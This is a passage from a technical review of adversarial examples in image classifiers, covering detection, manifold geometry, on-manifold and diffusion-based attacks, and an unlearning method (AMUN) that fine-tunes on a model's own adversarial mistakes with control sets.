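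Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, test images one at a time. They slide a dark square across the image, run the classifier at each of $n$ positions and average the entropy of its label probabilities:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\right)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ when the square is in position $i$. A 99-to-1 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and a 55-to-45 split has 0.99 bits. Adversarial images scored higher than their originals. Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was mostly above 62% and reached 96.5%. The score measures how easily the classifier's prediction changes, so an ordinary but ambiguous photograph could also score high.

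Attackers who knew how a detector worked have often beaten it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and adding a density estimate to the attack's objective made density-based detection much harder. Passing a detector is therefore poor evidence that an example belongs to the natural distribution, because the attacker may have exploited a flaw in the detector.

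### Why gradients point off the manifold

An attack follows the gradient of the loss, so it leaves the manifold if that gradient points away from it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, trace this to the way the decision boundary forms during training. They picture the data as a flat sheet in the middle of a cube, with clusters of two classes scattered across it. One might expect the boundary to become a vertical wall cutting the sheet between the clusters. They argue that it ends up lying almost flat along the sheet, after two phases:

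1. Clinging: the boundary starts above or below the sheet, and each correction for a misclassified example pushes it closer, until it runs alongside the data.
2. Dimpling: training bends the boundary slightly, so that it passes below the examples of one class and above those of the other.

Gentle bends are easier to learn than sharp ones, and shallow dimples are enough if the classifier's score changes steeply in the perpendicular direction. An attacker then needs only a tiny step up or down to cross the boundary. In the two-dimensional example, the weight of 20 on $x_2$ creates such a steep slope.

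Small networks went through both phases when trained on data lying on a line in a plane and on data lying on a plane in a cube. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary dropped early in training and then fluctuated. This result only weakly supports the model, because a boundary can come close to images without running along their manifold.

A short proof covers a simpler case, in which every training input lies exactly in a flat subspace $V$. Take a network with one hidden layer,

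$$f(x) = \sum_j u_j\,\phi(w_j \cdot x)$$

where $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. For a training input $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $w_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,u_j\,\phi'(w_j \cdot x)\,x$$

This is always a multiple of $x$, so it lies in $V$. Gradient descent therefore never changes the part of $w_j$ perpendicular to $V$, which keeps its random starting value. That part affects the score only when an attacker moves the input off $V$, so more data from $V$ would not correct it.

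To estimate roughly how much this can matter, suppose each input has 3,072 coordinates of typical size 1, the starting weights have variance 1/3,072, and each of $m$ hidden units has an output weight of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. If half the units are active, the perpendicular slope is about 0.7. An input with a score of 2 then needs a perpendicular step of about 2.8 to reach the boundary at zero, which is roughly 5% of the input's length of 55. Weight decay would reduce the problem because it shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and nothing in the data rebuilds the perpendicular part.

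The proof applies only loosely to real images and image classifiers, because real images lie near a curved manifold at best and the classifiers usually have a different kind of first layer. It also fails to explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, because two networks with different random starting weights would have unrelated perpendicular slopes. Shamir and colleagues call this transfer the main open problem for their model. Non-robust features, which predict the label in natural data, explain transfer more easily, since separately trained networks could learn the same ones.

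### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked beyond the neighbourhood of real images, at all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a cat class, this means every input with $p(\text{cat} \mid x) > 0.9$. To sample from this region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. They then measured the spread of the samples with the participation ratio,

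$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 10.

Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class had a ratio of about 10. The inputs that a standard network with 94.8% clean accuracy confidently assigned to a class had a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. On ImageNet, the ratio was about 20 for natural images and more than 130,000 for inputs that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a class. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results, and its region for a prompt of random letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom". Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so these differences in ratio probably correspond to much larger differences in volume.

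Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a spread-out region must pass close to almost any image. In their simplified model, the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in $D$ dimensions, and the expected squared distance to it from a random point includes the term $(D-d)/6$. With $D = 3{,}072$, that term is 509 for $d = 20$ and only 2 for $d = 3{,}060$. The expected squared distance between two random points is 512. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, down to about 250, and their regions lay further from random starting points.

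Strictly speaking, the region of inputs with a probability above 0.9 has all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is. A classifier's probabilities change continuously, so any input above 0.9 has a small ball around it that is also above 0.9. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread, and starting from noise that already varies in every direction raises this ratio.

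Even so, the samples from standard networks looked like noise, and the only recognisable samples were a few from the lowest-ratio classes of the most robust networks. Most inputs that a standard network would classify as a cat with high confidence are probably not natural images. This doesn't show whether a slightly altered photograph fits the natural data, because the samples began as noise.

### Direction relative to an estimated manifold

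Checking where an altered photograph lies relative to the manifold requires an estimate of the manifold around the original. In 2019, David Stutz and colleagues measured the distance from altered images to such estimates. Shamir and colleagues measured the direction of the alteration relative to the manifold, which they estimated with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to $k$ numbers and reconstructs it. They changed each of the $k$ numbers slightly in turn and recorded how the reconstruction changed. These changes span a flat approximation of the manifold, so any perturbation can be split into a part along it and a part perpendicular to it.

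On CIFAR-10, with $k = 128$, a PGD perturbation was on average 5.59 times as long as its part along the manifold. This sounds like strong evidence that attacks leave the manifold, but a random vector would have a ratio of about 4.89. Squaring the ratios gives the share of each perturbation's squared length that lies along the manifold:

| Dataset | PGD perturbation | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
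| MNIST | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.4% |

Nearly any small change to an input moves it off a low-dimensional manifold, and on two of the three datasets the attack stayed closer to the manifold than a random perturbation would. Shamir and colleagues add that the component of the perturbation along the manifold accounted for only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the classifier's scores on the three datasets. But when a perturbation follows the gradient of a linear score, each component's share of the change in score equals its share of the perturbation's squared length, so these percentages add little independent evidence.

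The estimate was also coarse. CIFAR-10 images lay on average 7.88 from their own reconstructions, while a typical adversarial perturbation was about 0.3 long. The paper's figure for mean squared error implies a smaller gap of about 0.55. Because both gaps are larger than the perturbation, the estimate can at most indicate a direction, and cannot show that the original photograph was on the manifold and the altered copy off it.

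The result can depend on how the manifold is estimated. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used the directions in which each class's training images vary most. Attacks of equal size on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy to 12% along the top 500 directions and to 22% along the bottom 500, so by this estimate the manifold directions are more vulnerable. But a flat space of 500 directions contains many images that no camera would produce, so some of these "on-manifold" examples may be unnatural too.

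Both the likelihood tests and the batch detectors show that ordinary adversarial examples differ measurably from clean images, and the autoencoder results show that most of the change is perpendicular to the directions in which natural images vary. Conclusions about how far a particular example lies from the manifold, and whether leaving it is what fools the classifier, depend on how the manifold is estimated. Anyone checking images before fine-tuning should run the same test on clean images and on images with equally large random noise added. If the noisy images also fail, the test has detected only that the pixels were altered, so its result can't explain why training on adversarial examples has a different effect from training on noise.

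## Making adversarial examples that stay on the data distribution

Researchers can keep adversarial examples on the data distribution by restricting the attack to natural inputs, rather than testing the examples after making them. The attack must also preserve the input's true class, because if it turns a picture into one of a ship, the model is correct to label it a ship. Both conditions are easy to guarantee for artificial data, where researchers know the distribution, but hard for photographs.

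### Errors on a sphere

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used data whose distribution has an exact formula. Each input is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Half the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

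The attack is PGD with a different projection. After each step of size 0.01, it rescales the point to its original length, which puts it back on its sphere. The attack runs for up to 1,000 steps and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the point. The true label depends only on the point's length, so every result is a natural input with its label unchanged.

With $n = 500$, the researchers trained a small network on 50 million points. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points, but the attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

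The explanation lies in the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, where nearly all of the surface is close to the equator. A region holding 1% of the surface, even one gathered tightly around a pole, reaches almost to the equator and so comes close to most points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier has error rate $\mu$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

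$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $n = 500$, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Cutting the errors by a factor of 100,000 only about doubles the distance.

Adversarial examples can therefore lie on the data distribution even when a model's accuracy is nearly perfect. In another test, the researchers started a simpler network at a perfect solution and continued training it on a million points. Its average loss fell, yet within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

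The same geometry probably does not explain errors on real images. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay an average of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, though the geometry would have allowed them to be much farther. The attack on the spheres also found no errors when $n$ was between 10 and 90, a range that includes Pope and colleagues' estimates of CIFAR-10's dimension, which run from 13 to 26.

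### Curves with a computable label

The Squiggles drawings are closer to real images, and one class can change gradually into another. Kindermans and Staats found that attacking the latent variables behind each drawing did far less damage than attacking its pixels. The latent attack is possible because every step from the latent variables to the curve, the pixels and then the classifier's scores has a gradient. A separate geometry program determines the true label of the altered drawing.

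Relabelling the drawings changed the result, because keeping the original labels, as pixel attacks normally do, would have counted many correct predictions as errors. Larger moves in latent space changed the true label more often, and beyond a certain size they also made the drawings easier to classify. The attack was most effective with a latent distance limit of 0.075 and less effective with larger limits.

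The remaining errors were mostly on hard drawings. Kindermans and Staats measured difficulty by the smallest move in latent space they found that changed a drawing's true label. A move of 0.01875, the smallest they tried, changed the label of 6% of ordinary drawings and 53% of those the classifier got wrong without any attack. The percentage for on-manifold adversarial examples was in between, and many of them looked ambiguous to people. With drawings twice as wide and high, the strongest latent attack lowered accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%.

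The results on Squiggles and the spheres may differ partly because their classes are separated differently. The two spheres never touch, so no input is ambiguous and every error is obvious. In Squiggles, a small change can make a curve touch itself, and the classifier made most of its mistakes near the point where this happens.

### Searching a learned manifold

For handwriting and photographs, researchers have to learn an approximate manifold from examples. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, which appeared at a conference the following year, gave the standard definition. An on-manifold adversarial example for an input $x$ with label $y$ is an altered version $\tilde{x}$ such that

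$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \text{ for every } y' \neq y$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $p$ is the natural data distribution. In other words, the model's prediction changes but the most probable true label doesn't.

The two-dimensional example shows how restrictive this is. Its data lie close to the line $x_2 = 0$, and the classifier's score is $x_1 + 20x_2$. An attacker who starts at (1, 0) and stays exactly on the line can flip the prediction only by making $x_1$ negative, which also makes −1 the more probable true label. On the data distribution, the classifier errs only where the small natural variation in $x_2$ is enough to flip its prediction. At (0.1, −0.01) the score is −0.1, so the model predicts −1 although +1 is more probable. This point is an ordinary distance from the line, and like the hard Squiggles drawings, it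 lies near the true class boundary.

The definition applies to the correct label. Paired with the model's wrong label, the input is still natural but the pair is not.

To find such examples, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class. Each one has an encoder, which turns an image into ten latent numbers, and a decoder, which turns ten numbers back into an image. The search goes as follows:

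1. Encode the image $x$ with the model for its class, giving latent numbers $z$.
2. Look for a change $\zeta$, at most 0.3 in each number, that raises the classifier's loss on the decoded image $\text{dec}(z + \zeta)$.
3. Keep the latent numbers between −2 and 2, the range where most of the model's training images should lie.
4. Stop when the classifier's prediction for the decoded image is wrong.

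A decoder trained only on eights should produce only eights, which is meant to preserve the true label. On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, one successful attack removed the tail of an 8. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, another removed the collar of a pullover. Ordinary attacks on the same images made changes that looked like random noise.

On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. When Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell along with the test error, while that of the ordinary attack barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that a test set measures. The link between on-manifold success rate and test error was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where their generative models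 were less accurate.

### Measuring the distance to the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also measured how far adversarial examples were from the manifold. They made a dataset called FONTS by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 typefaces, so they knew its manifold exactly. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image that these transformations could produce from the same letter and typeface. This was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about the full length of the perturbation, and the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold.

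For EMNIST, they approximated the manifold by the flat space through the original image and the adversarial example's 50 nearest neighbours. Ordinary adversarial examples were again about as far from the manifold as from the original image, and on-manifold examples were clearly closer to it.

As with the autoencoder results, the right angle by itself is weak evidence, because even a random perturbation would have about 99.6% of its length perpendicular to the six directions in which a FONTS image can change, and about 97% perpendicular to the 50 directions used on EMNIST. The gap between the two kinds of adversarial example is more informative, because it shows that the latent search kept images nearer to the estimated manifold. The measurement requires the original image, so researchers can use it to check an example they have just built, but not to tell whether an unfamiliar image has been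 attacked.

### Projecting each step of the attack

Another approach keeps the attack in pixel space but limits its directions. Shamir and colleagues used their autoencoder's local approximation of the manifold, described earlier, to project every PGD step onto directions either along the manifold or perpendicular to it.

The two attacks produced very different changes. Steps along the manifold turned a CIFAR-10 plane towards a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings. Steps off the manifold added faint noise around the object. The attack along the manifold also had to go several times further:

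| Dataset | Along the manifold | Along random directions (expected) | Off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.64 | 7.0 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.23 | 4.9 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 5.70 | 6.5 | 1.02 |

The figures are average distances to an adversarial example, as multiples of the distance that unrestricted PGD needed. The middle column gives the multiple predicted for a linear score when the attacker can use only $k$ randomly chosen directions out of $n$, which is $\sqrt{n/k}$. Most of the extra distance thus comes from having fewer directions. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where attacks along the manifold needed a larger distance than predicted for the same number of random directions.

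The visible changes are better evidence that the manifold's directions are special, but the autoencoder's directions are image-like, so some visible structure was likely. On ImageNet, the changes were too small to noticeably alter the picture. Shamir and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, so its "manifold" contained no birds. The attack followed directions in which planes and cars vary, so it may not have ended on a natural image.

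Recent methods allow this kind of imprecision. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) pulls the image back towards the manifold during the attack while keeping it within the distance limit, and notes that the projection need not be exact in practice. Stronger generative models bring the image closer to the manifold but require more computation.

In *OMG-ATTACK*, Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023) trained one network to produce perturbations that fool both the target classifier and a discriminator, a second network trained to tell the altered images from real ones. Training failed with an $\ell_\infty$ limit because the discriminator could always recognise the altered images. They then limited the average change per pixel instead, which lets an attack concentrate its changes in a few places. This suggests that the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit may make it hard to stay near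 natural data.

### Attack rates with learned generators

Xiao and colleagues ran PGD on the latent variables of generative models that take the class as an input. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy under this attack and under ordinary PGD.

| Dataset and training | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
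| ImageNet, standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

They conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones. For models with standard training, this is true only on CIFAR-10, where the difference is two percentage points. The difference is large for adversarially trained models, but those models were trained only on small pixel changes, and the latent attack has no pixel limit. The researchers limited it in latent space instead, based on how good the generated images looked, so the two attacks are not of equal size.

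The CIFAR-10 result also looks very different from the Squiggles result, where accuracy under a latent attack was 94.8%. There are at least three possible reasons, and attack rates can't distinguish them. The CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on far fewer images, so it may have had more real generalisation errors to find. The generator may have produced images that lie off the true manifold. The attack may also have changed the true class, in which case some of the "errors" were correct predictions.

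To check whether the generator itself causes errors, a researcher can encode and decode each image without changing the latent variables, then run the classifier on the result. If accuracy has already dropped, the reconstruction is responsible for some of the errors. The choice of generator also affects how realistic the examples are. When Stutz and colleagues used CelebA, a set of face photographs, most of their on-manifold examples were not very realistic.

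### Diffusion models

Most newer attacks of this kind use diffusion models, which produce much better images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. *ScoreAdv* (2025) adds an attack to each step:

1. The diffusion model removes some noise from the current image.
2. The attacker shifts the result along the gradient that raises the target classifier's probability for a chosen wrong class.
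3. The attacker blends in a reference image with a matching amount of noise, and the result goes into the next step.

Leaving out the reference image and the scaling for noise, the direction of movement in such attacks is roughly

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) + s\,\nabla_x \log q(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the true class, $\tilde{y}$ the chosen wrong class, $q$ the classifier's label probability and $s$ the strength of the attack. The left-hand term pulls towards natural images of class $y$, and the right-hand term pulls towards anything that the classifier labels $\tilde{y}$. Nothing in the sum forces the final image to be natural.

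Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, argue that the diffusion model's pull toward natural images and the attack's pull toward misclassification often leave the image just off the manifold, where ordinary adversarial examples already lie. They compared images generated with and without the attack and found that the difference could be as small as an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Such an image looks natural because the diffusion model made nearly all of it, but a faint off-manifold pattern fools the classifier. Anyone using these methods can check for this by making the same comparison.

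Their own method averages the classifier's scores over altered copies of the image, such as rotated or cropped ones, because small perturbations often stop fooling the classifier after such changes. Averaging alone did not produce natural mistakes, so they also steer the image towards features of both classes. The resulting images fooled other classifiers more often than those from earlier methods. As a group, they also resembled real misclassified photographs more closely, based on a comparison of image feature statistics. Like the batch detectors described earlier, this comparison is of little use for judging a single image.

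*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) describes adversarial laser-scanner images generated from scratch as "remaining on the benign data manifold". These methods aim to keep examples on the manifold, but using a generative model doesn't establish that they stay there.

People can at least check whether adversarial images look real. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate real images and images from six attacks, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Three of the attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models. An attack passed only if a statistical test gave positive evidence that its images' average rating was within 0.2 points of the real images' average. None of the six passed, including ACA, which searches along a low-dimensional manifold inside a diffusion model.

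The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which resists small changes, so they probably had to alter the images more than they would for an ordinary classifier. About 60% of the attempts still failed. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats keeping the image visually consistent and fooling the classifier as inherently conflicting goals, and handles them in separate stages.

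### When the true class changes

An ordinary attack with a small limit on pixel changes can reuse the original label, but an attack in latent space usually can't, because a small latent change may change the object itself. Stutz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a handwritten 5 that becomes more likely to be a 6. Their class-specific decoders reduce the risk, but a decoder trained on untidy fives may still produce an image most people would read as a 6. Steering an image towards features of two classes, as Collins and colleagues do, could also leave it with two reasonable labels.

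This matters for fine-tuning on wrong labels. Suppose an attack turns an image of a plane into a convincing image of a bird, and the classifier predicts "bird". The attack counts as a success because the prediction differs from the original label, but "bird" is correct for the new image. Fine-tuning on many such images with their predicted labels would be close to ordinary training, so good clean accuracy afterwards would not be surprising.

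Fazlija and colleagues count an altered image as an adversarial example only if the label people most often give it is the same as for the original. They also start only from images that contain a single ImageNet object and that the classifier already labels correctly, which rules out attacks that switch the prediction to another valid label. To check that the label hasn't changed, researchers can ask several people to label the altered images without seeing the originals, and discard any image whose most common label is different. In synthetic datasets such as Squiggles, a program can label and filter every image.

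### Photographs that nobody altered

The surest way to stay on the natural distribution is to find unmodified photographs that the model already misclassifies. ImageNet-A, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, is a collection of such photographs, chosen because a standard classifier got them wrong. Researchers often call them natural adversarial examples.

These photographs avoid the problem of a faulty generator, and their true class cannot have changed. Collins and colleagues describe the usual explanation for the mistakes, that classifiers rely on context. A model that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may misclassify a shark lying on sand. Different classifiers often learn the same shortcuts, so the same photographs tend to fool many of them.

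Natural images that a model misclassifies are still not a random sample of natural data. They over-represent unusual scenes, and probably also images near the boundary between two classes. Fine-tuning on them with the model's wrong labels would therefore differ from fine-tuning on ordinary adversarial examples in other ways besides using natural inputs. A researcher could collect misclassified images from the CIFAR-10 test set, where a classifier with 95% clean accuracy gets about 500 of the 10,000 images wrong. The researcher would have to collect them from one half of the test set and measure clean accuracy on the other half, because removing only the misclassified images would raise the starting accuracy to 100%.

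## Fine-tuning on the model's own mistakes, with control sets

The central experiment uses ordinary PGD examples, which probably lie slightly off the data manifold. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on these images, using its own wrong predictions as labels, then repeated the fine-tuning with control sets that had different inputs, different labels or both.

### Unlearning by lowering confidence

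The experiment comes from research on machine unlearning. Under privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on that data may still retain information about it. Retraining the model from scratch without the data solves this exactly, but takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Approximate methods instead adjust the trained model's weights until it behaves like a retrained one. The training images to remove are called the forget set, and the others are the remaining data. A company may have access only to the forget set, for example because privacy rules restrict its access to the remaining data.

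Unlearning should make a model less confident about the images it is meant to forget, but the model should still classify most of them correctly. This is how a model behaves when it is retrained without those images. When the researchers retrained a ResNet-18 without 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, it correctly classified 94.49% of the removed images (the forget set), 94.33% of the test set and 100% of the remaining training images. Its accuracy on the forget set was close to its test accuracy because it hadn't trained on either set, and it was less confident about the forget set than about the images it had trained on.

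Researchers check this with a membership inference attack, which predicts from a model's outputs whether an image was in the training data. They score the attack by AUC, as they do detectors of adversarial examples, so 50% means the attack distinguishes the forget set from the test set no better than chance.

Adversarial Machine UNlearning (AMUN), proposed by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, lowers the model's confidence on each forget image by placing a contradicting example next to it. The original image $x$ keeps its correct label $y$, and an adversarial copy $x'$ gets the wrong label $y'$ that the model predicts for it. Fitting both requires a decision boundary in the narrow gap between them, which makes it hard for the model to stay very confident about $x$. The researchers expected this change to stay local because $x$ and $x'$ are much closer together than any two training images.

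### Searching for a nearby mistake

To find $x'$, the researchers use the procedure from the second section, which doubles the distance limit $\epsilon$ until 50 steps of PGD produce a mistake. The limit is in the $\ell_2$ norm, and each step has length $0.1\epsilon$. Ten steps in a straight line would reach the limit, so the other 40 steps can be used to increase the loss without exceeding it.

The search finds a nearby mistake, but usually not the nearest one. In the ten-number example from the first section, the input has a score of −3 and the weights have an $\ell_2$ length of $\sqrt{10}$, so the boundary is $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ away. A search that starts at $\epsilon = 0.1$ fails at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, then succeeds at 1.6. PGD keeps raising the loss until it reaches the limit, so the final input is 1.6 away from the original. Its score is about 2.06, so the model gives the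 wrong class a probability of 89%.

A search that starts at $\epsilon = 0.12$ instead succeeds at 0.96, just past the boundary, where the probability of the wrong class is 51%. The loss on the wrong label is 0.68 for this example and 0.12 for the other. The starting value of $\epsilon$ can therefore affect how much the model still has to learn from an example, even though both examples are its own mistakes.

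### The control sets

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They drew 10% of the training images at random (5,000 images) and made one adversarial example from each. A second version used 50% (25,000 images). They then fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.01 and cutting it tenfold every five epochs.

On this schedule, the first five epochs account for 90% of the total learning rate, so most of the movement in the weights probably happens early. The starting rate is also 1,000 times the final rate of the original training. Fine-tuning at that rate could disturb the model even if every label were correct, so the experiment included a baseline with the original images and labels.

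| Fine-tuning set | Input | Label | Does the original model predict this label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial set | $x'$ | $y'$ | Always |
| Clean baseline | $x$ | $y$ | Nearly always |
| Clean input, adversarial label | $x$ | $y'$ | Almost never |
| Clean input, random wrong label | $x$ | Any class except $y$ and $y'$ | Almost never |
| Adversarial input, other wrong label | $x'$ | Any class except $y$ and $y'$ | Never |
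| Random input, adversarial label | Random point as far from $x$ as $x'$ is | $y'$ | Probably rarely |

The last column follows from how the sets are built. The model classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation rarely changes a prediction.

One control pairs clean inputs with the adversarial labels, removing only the perturbation. It tests whether the choice of wrong label is enough to protect accuracy, since an untargeted attack tends to produce mild mistakes, and calling a cat a dog might do less damage than calling it a truck. A second control uses random perturbations of the same size to test whether any small change to the pixels would work as well as the attack's. A third gives the adversarial inputs a different wrong label, changing only whether the label matches the model's prediction.

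The researchers added each set to three different amounts of clean data:

1. The full training set, so that 5,000 adversarial examples make up 9% of the mixture.
2. Only the clean images from which they made the adversarial examples, with correct labels, so that adversarial examples make up half.
3. No clean data at all.

The first two mixtures put the control sets with clean inputs at a particular disadvantage. With these controls, the same image appears twice, once with its correct label and once with a wrong one, and no classifier can fit both. The best it can do is give each label a probability of one half, which leaves a loss of 0.69 on each copy. An adversarial example differs slightly from its original, so a flexible enough network could fit both labels.

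### What happened to clean accuracy

Adding adversarial examples to the full training set left clean accuracy about the same as in the clean baseline. Adding them to only the matching clean images lowered accuracy slightly. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples alone lowered it further, but the model remained "noticeably accurate" even though every label was wrong. The results for 50% of the training data were similar.

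The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of values. In summarizing them, the researchers write that test accuracy "does not deteriorate" even when they fine-tune on the adversarial set alone, but just before that they write that "the degradation in test accuracy increases for this case". Both statements also appear in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis. They are compatible only if "deteriorate" means something like "collapse". The model lost some clean accuracy, and lost more as the share of clean data fell, but it did not forget catastrophically.

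Replacing the adversarial set with any of the four mislabelled control sets reduced accuracy significantly, and the drop was largest when there was little or no clean data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that fine-tuning on clean inputs with adversarial labels caused catastrophic forgetting even when the mixture included the full training set.

The control that pairs real photographs with the same labels as the adversarial set is the most informative about distribution membership. Its inputs are at least as natural as the adversarial images, yet fine-tuning on it reduced clean accuracy far more, so natural inputs cannot be what protected the model. Unlike all four controls, the adversarial set has labels that match the model's predictions, which places it in the model-imposed distribution. This match also gives it a much lower initial loss, so the controls cannot show whether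 distribution membership or low initial loss protected the model.

Runs on different mixtures are harder to compare than runs within one mixture, where all the sets have the same number of images. At the same batch size, twenty epochs on 55,000 images involve eleven times as many updates as twenty epochs on 5,000. The run on adversarial examples alone lost the most accuracy despite having the fewest updates, so the difference in harm per update may be larger than the curves show.

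### Clean accuracy after unlearning

Most of the paper's unlearning experiments do not test adversarial examples alone. AMUN normally fine-tunes on the adversarial examples and the correctly labeled forget set, plus the remaining data when they are available. For very large forget sets, the researchers got somewhat better results by leaving out the original forget images, so the 50% figures below may come from a different mixture than the 10% figures.

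| Clean accuracy | Forget 10% | Forget 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 94.33% | 91.85% |
| AMUN with the remaining data | 93.45% | 92.39% |
| AMUN without the remaining data | 91.67% | 89.43% |

Each AMUN figure is an average over 27 runs, using three trained models, three random forget sets of the given size, and three runs for each pairing of model and forget set. The reported spread was at most 0.22 percentage points, so the differences are not due to chance.

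The retrained model is the right standard for unlearning, but a poor baseline for measuring the harm that fine-tuning does, because training on fewer images lowers its own accuracy. When the forget set contained half the data, AMUN could score higher than a retrained model because it started from a model trained on the full dataset.

It is better to compare AMUN with the original model, whose clean accuracy was probably about 94.5%, judging by the rival methods that hardly changed it. On that basis, AMUN lost about one or two points with the remaining data, and about three or five without it. A fall from 94.5% to 89.43% nearly doubles the errors, from about 550 to 1,057 of the 10,000 test images, though accuracy is still far above the 10% that random guessing would give.

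The changes also extended beyond the images used for fine-tuning. After AMUN removed 10% of the training data without access to the rest, accuracy on the forget set was 94.28%, close to the retrained model's 94.49%. Accuracy on the remaining training images was 97.47%. The original model had almost certainly classified nearly all of these correctly, so about one in forty changed from right to wrong. The forget images changed more often, as intended, even though the fine-tuning data included them with their correct labels.

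The researchers also removed 5,000 images in five batches of 1,000. When they did this without using the remaining data, the model's accuracy on both training and test images declined over successive batches. They attribute this to the small number of images the model sees at each step, and suggest waiting until several removal requests have accumulated or mixing in at least a sample of the remaining data.

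### Why the learning rate has to be controlled

Several rival methods without access to the remaining data kept higher clean accuracy than AMUN, although they fine-tune on clean images with wrong labels. At first sight this contradicts the control experiment. The other columns of the results resolve it. These figures are for a forget set of 10%:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on forget set | Membership attack AUC |
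|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 94.33% | 94.49% | 50.00% |
| AMUN | 91.67% | 94.28% | 52.24% |
| Random wrong labels | 94.45% | 100.00% | 61.85% |
| Adversarial labels on clean images | 94.48% | 100.00% | 61.41% |
| Random wrong labels, selected weights only | 94.47% | 100.00% | 61.09% |
| Gradient ascent on correct labels | 5.09% | 4.77% | 49.78% |

The three methods that kept about 94.5% clean accuracy did so because they hardly changed the model. The resulting models still classified every forget image correctly, even though they had supposedly been trained on wrong labels for those images, and the membership attack remained fairly successful.

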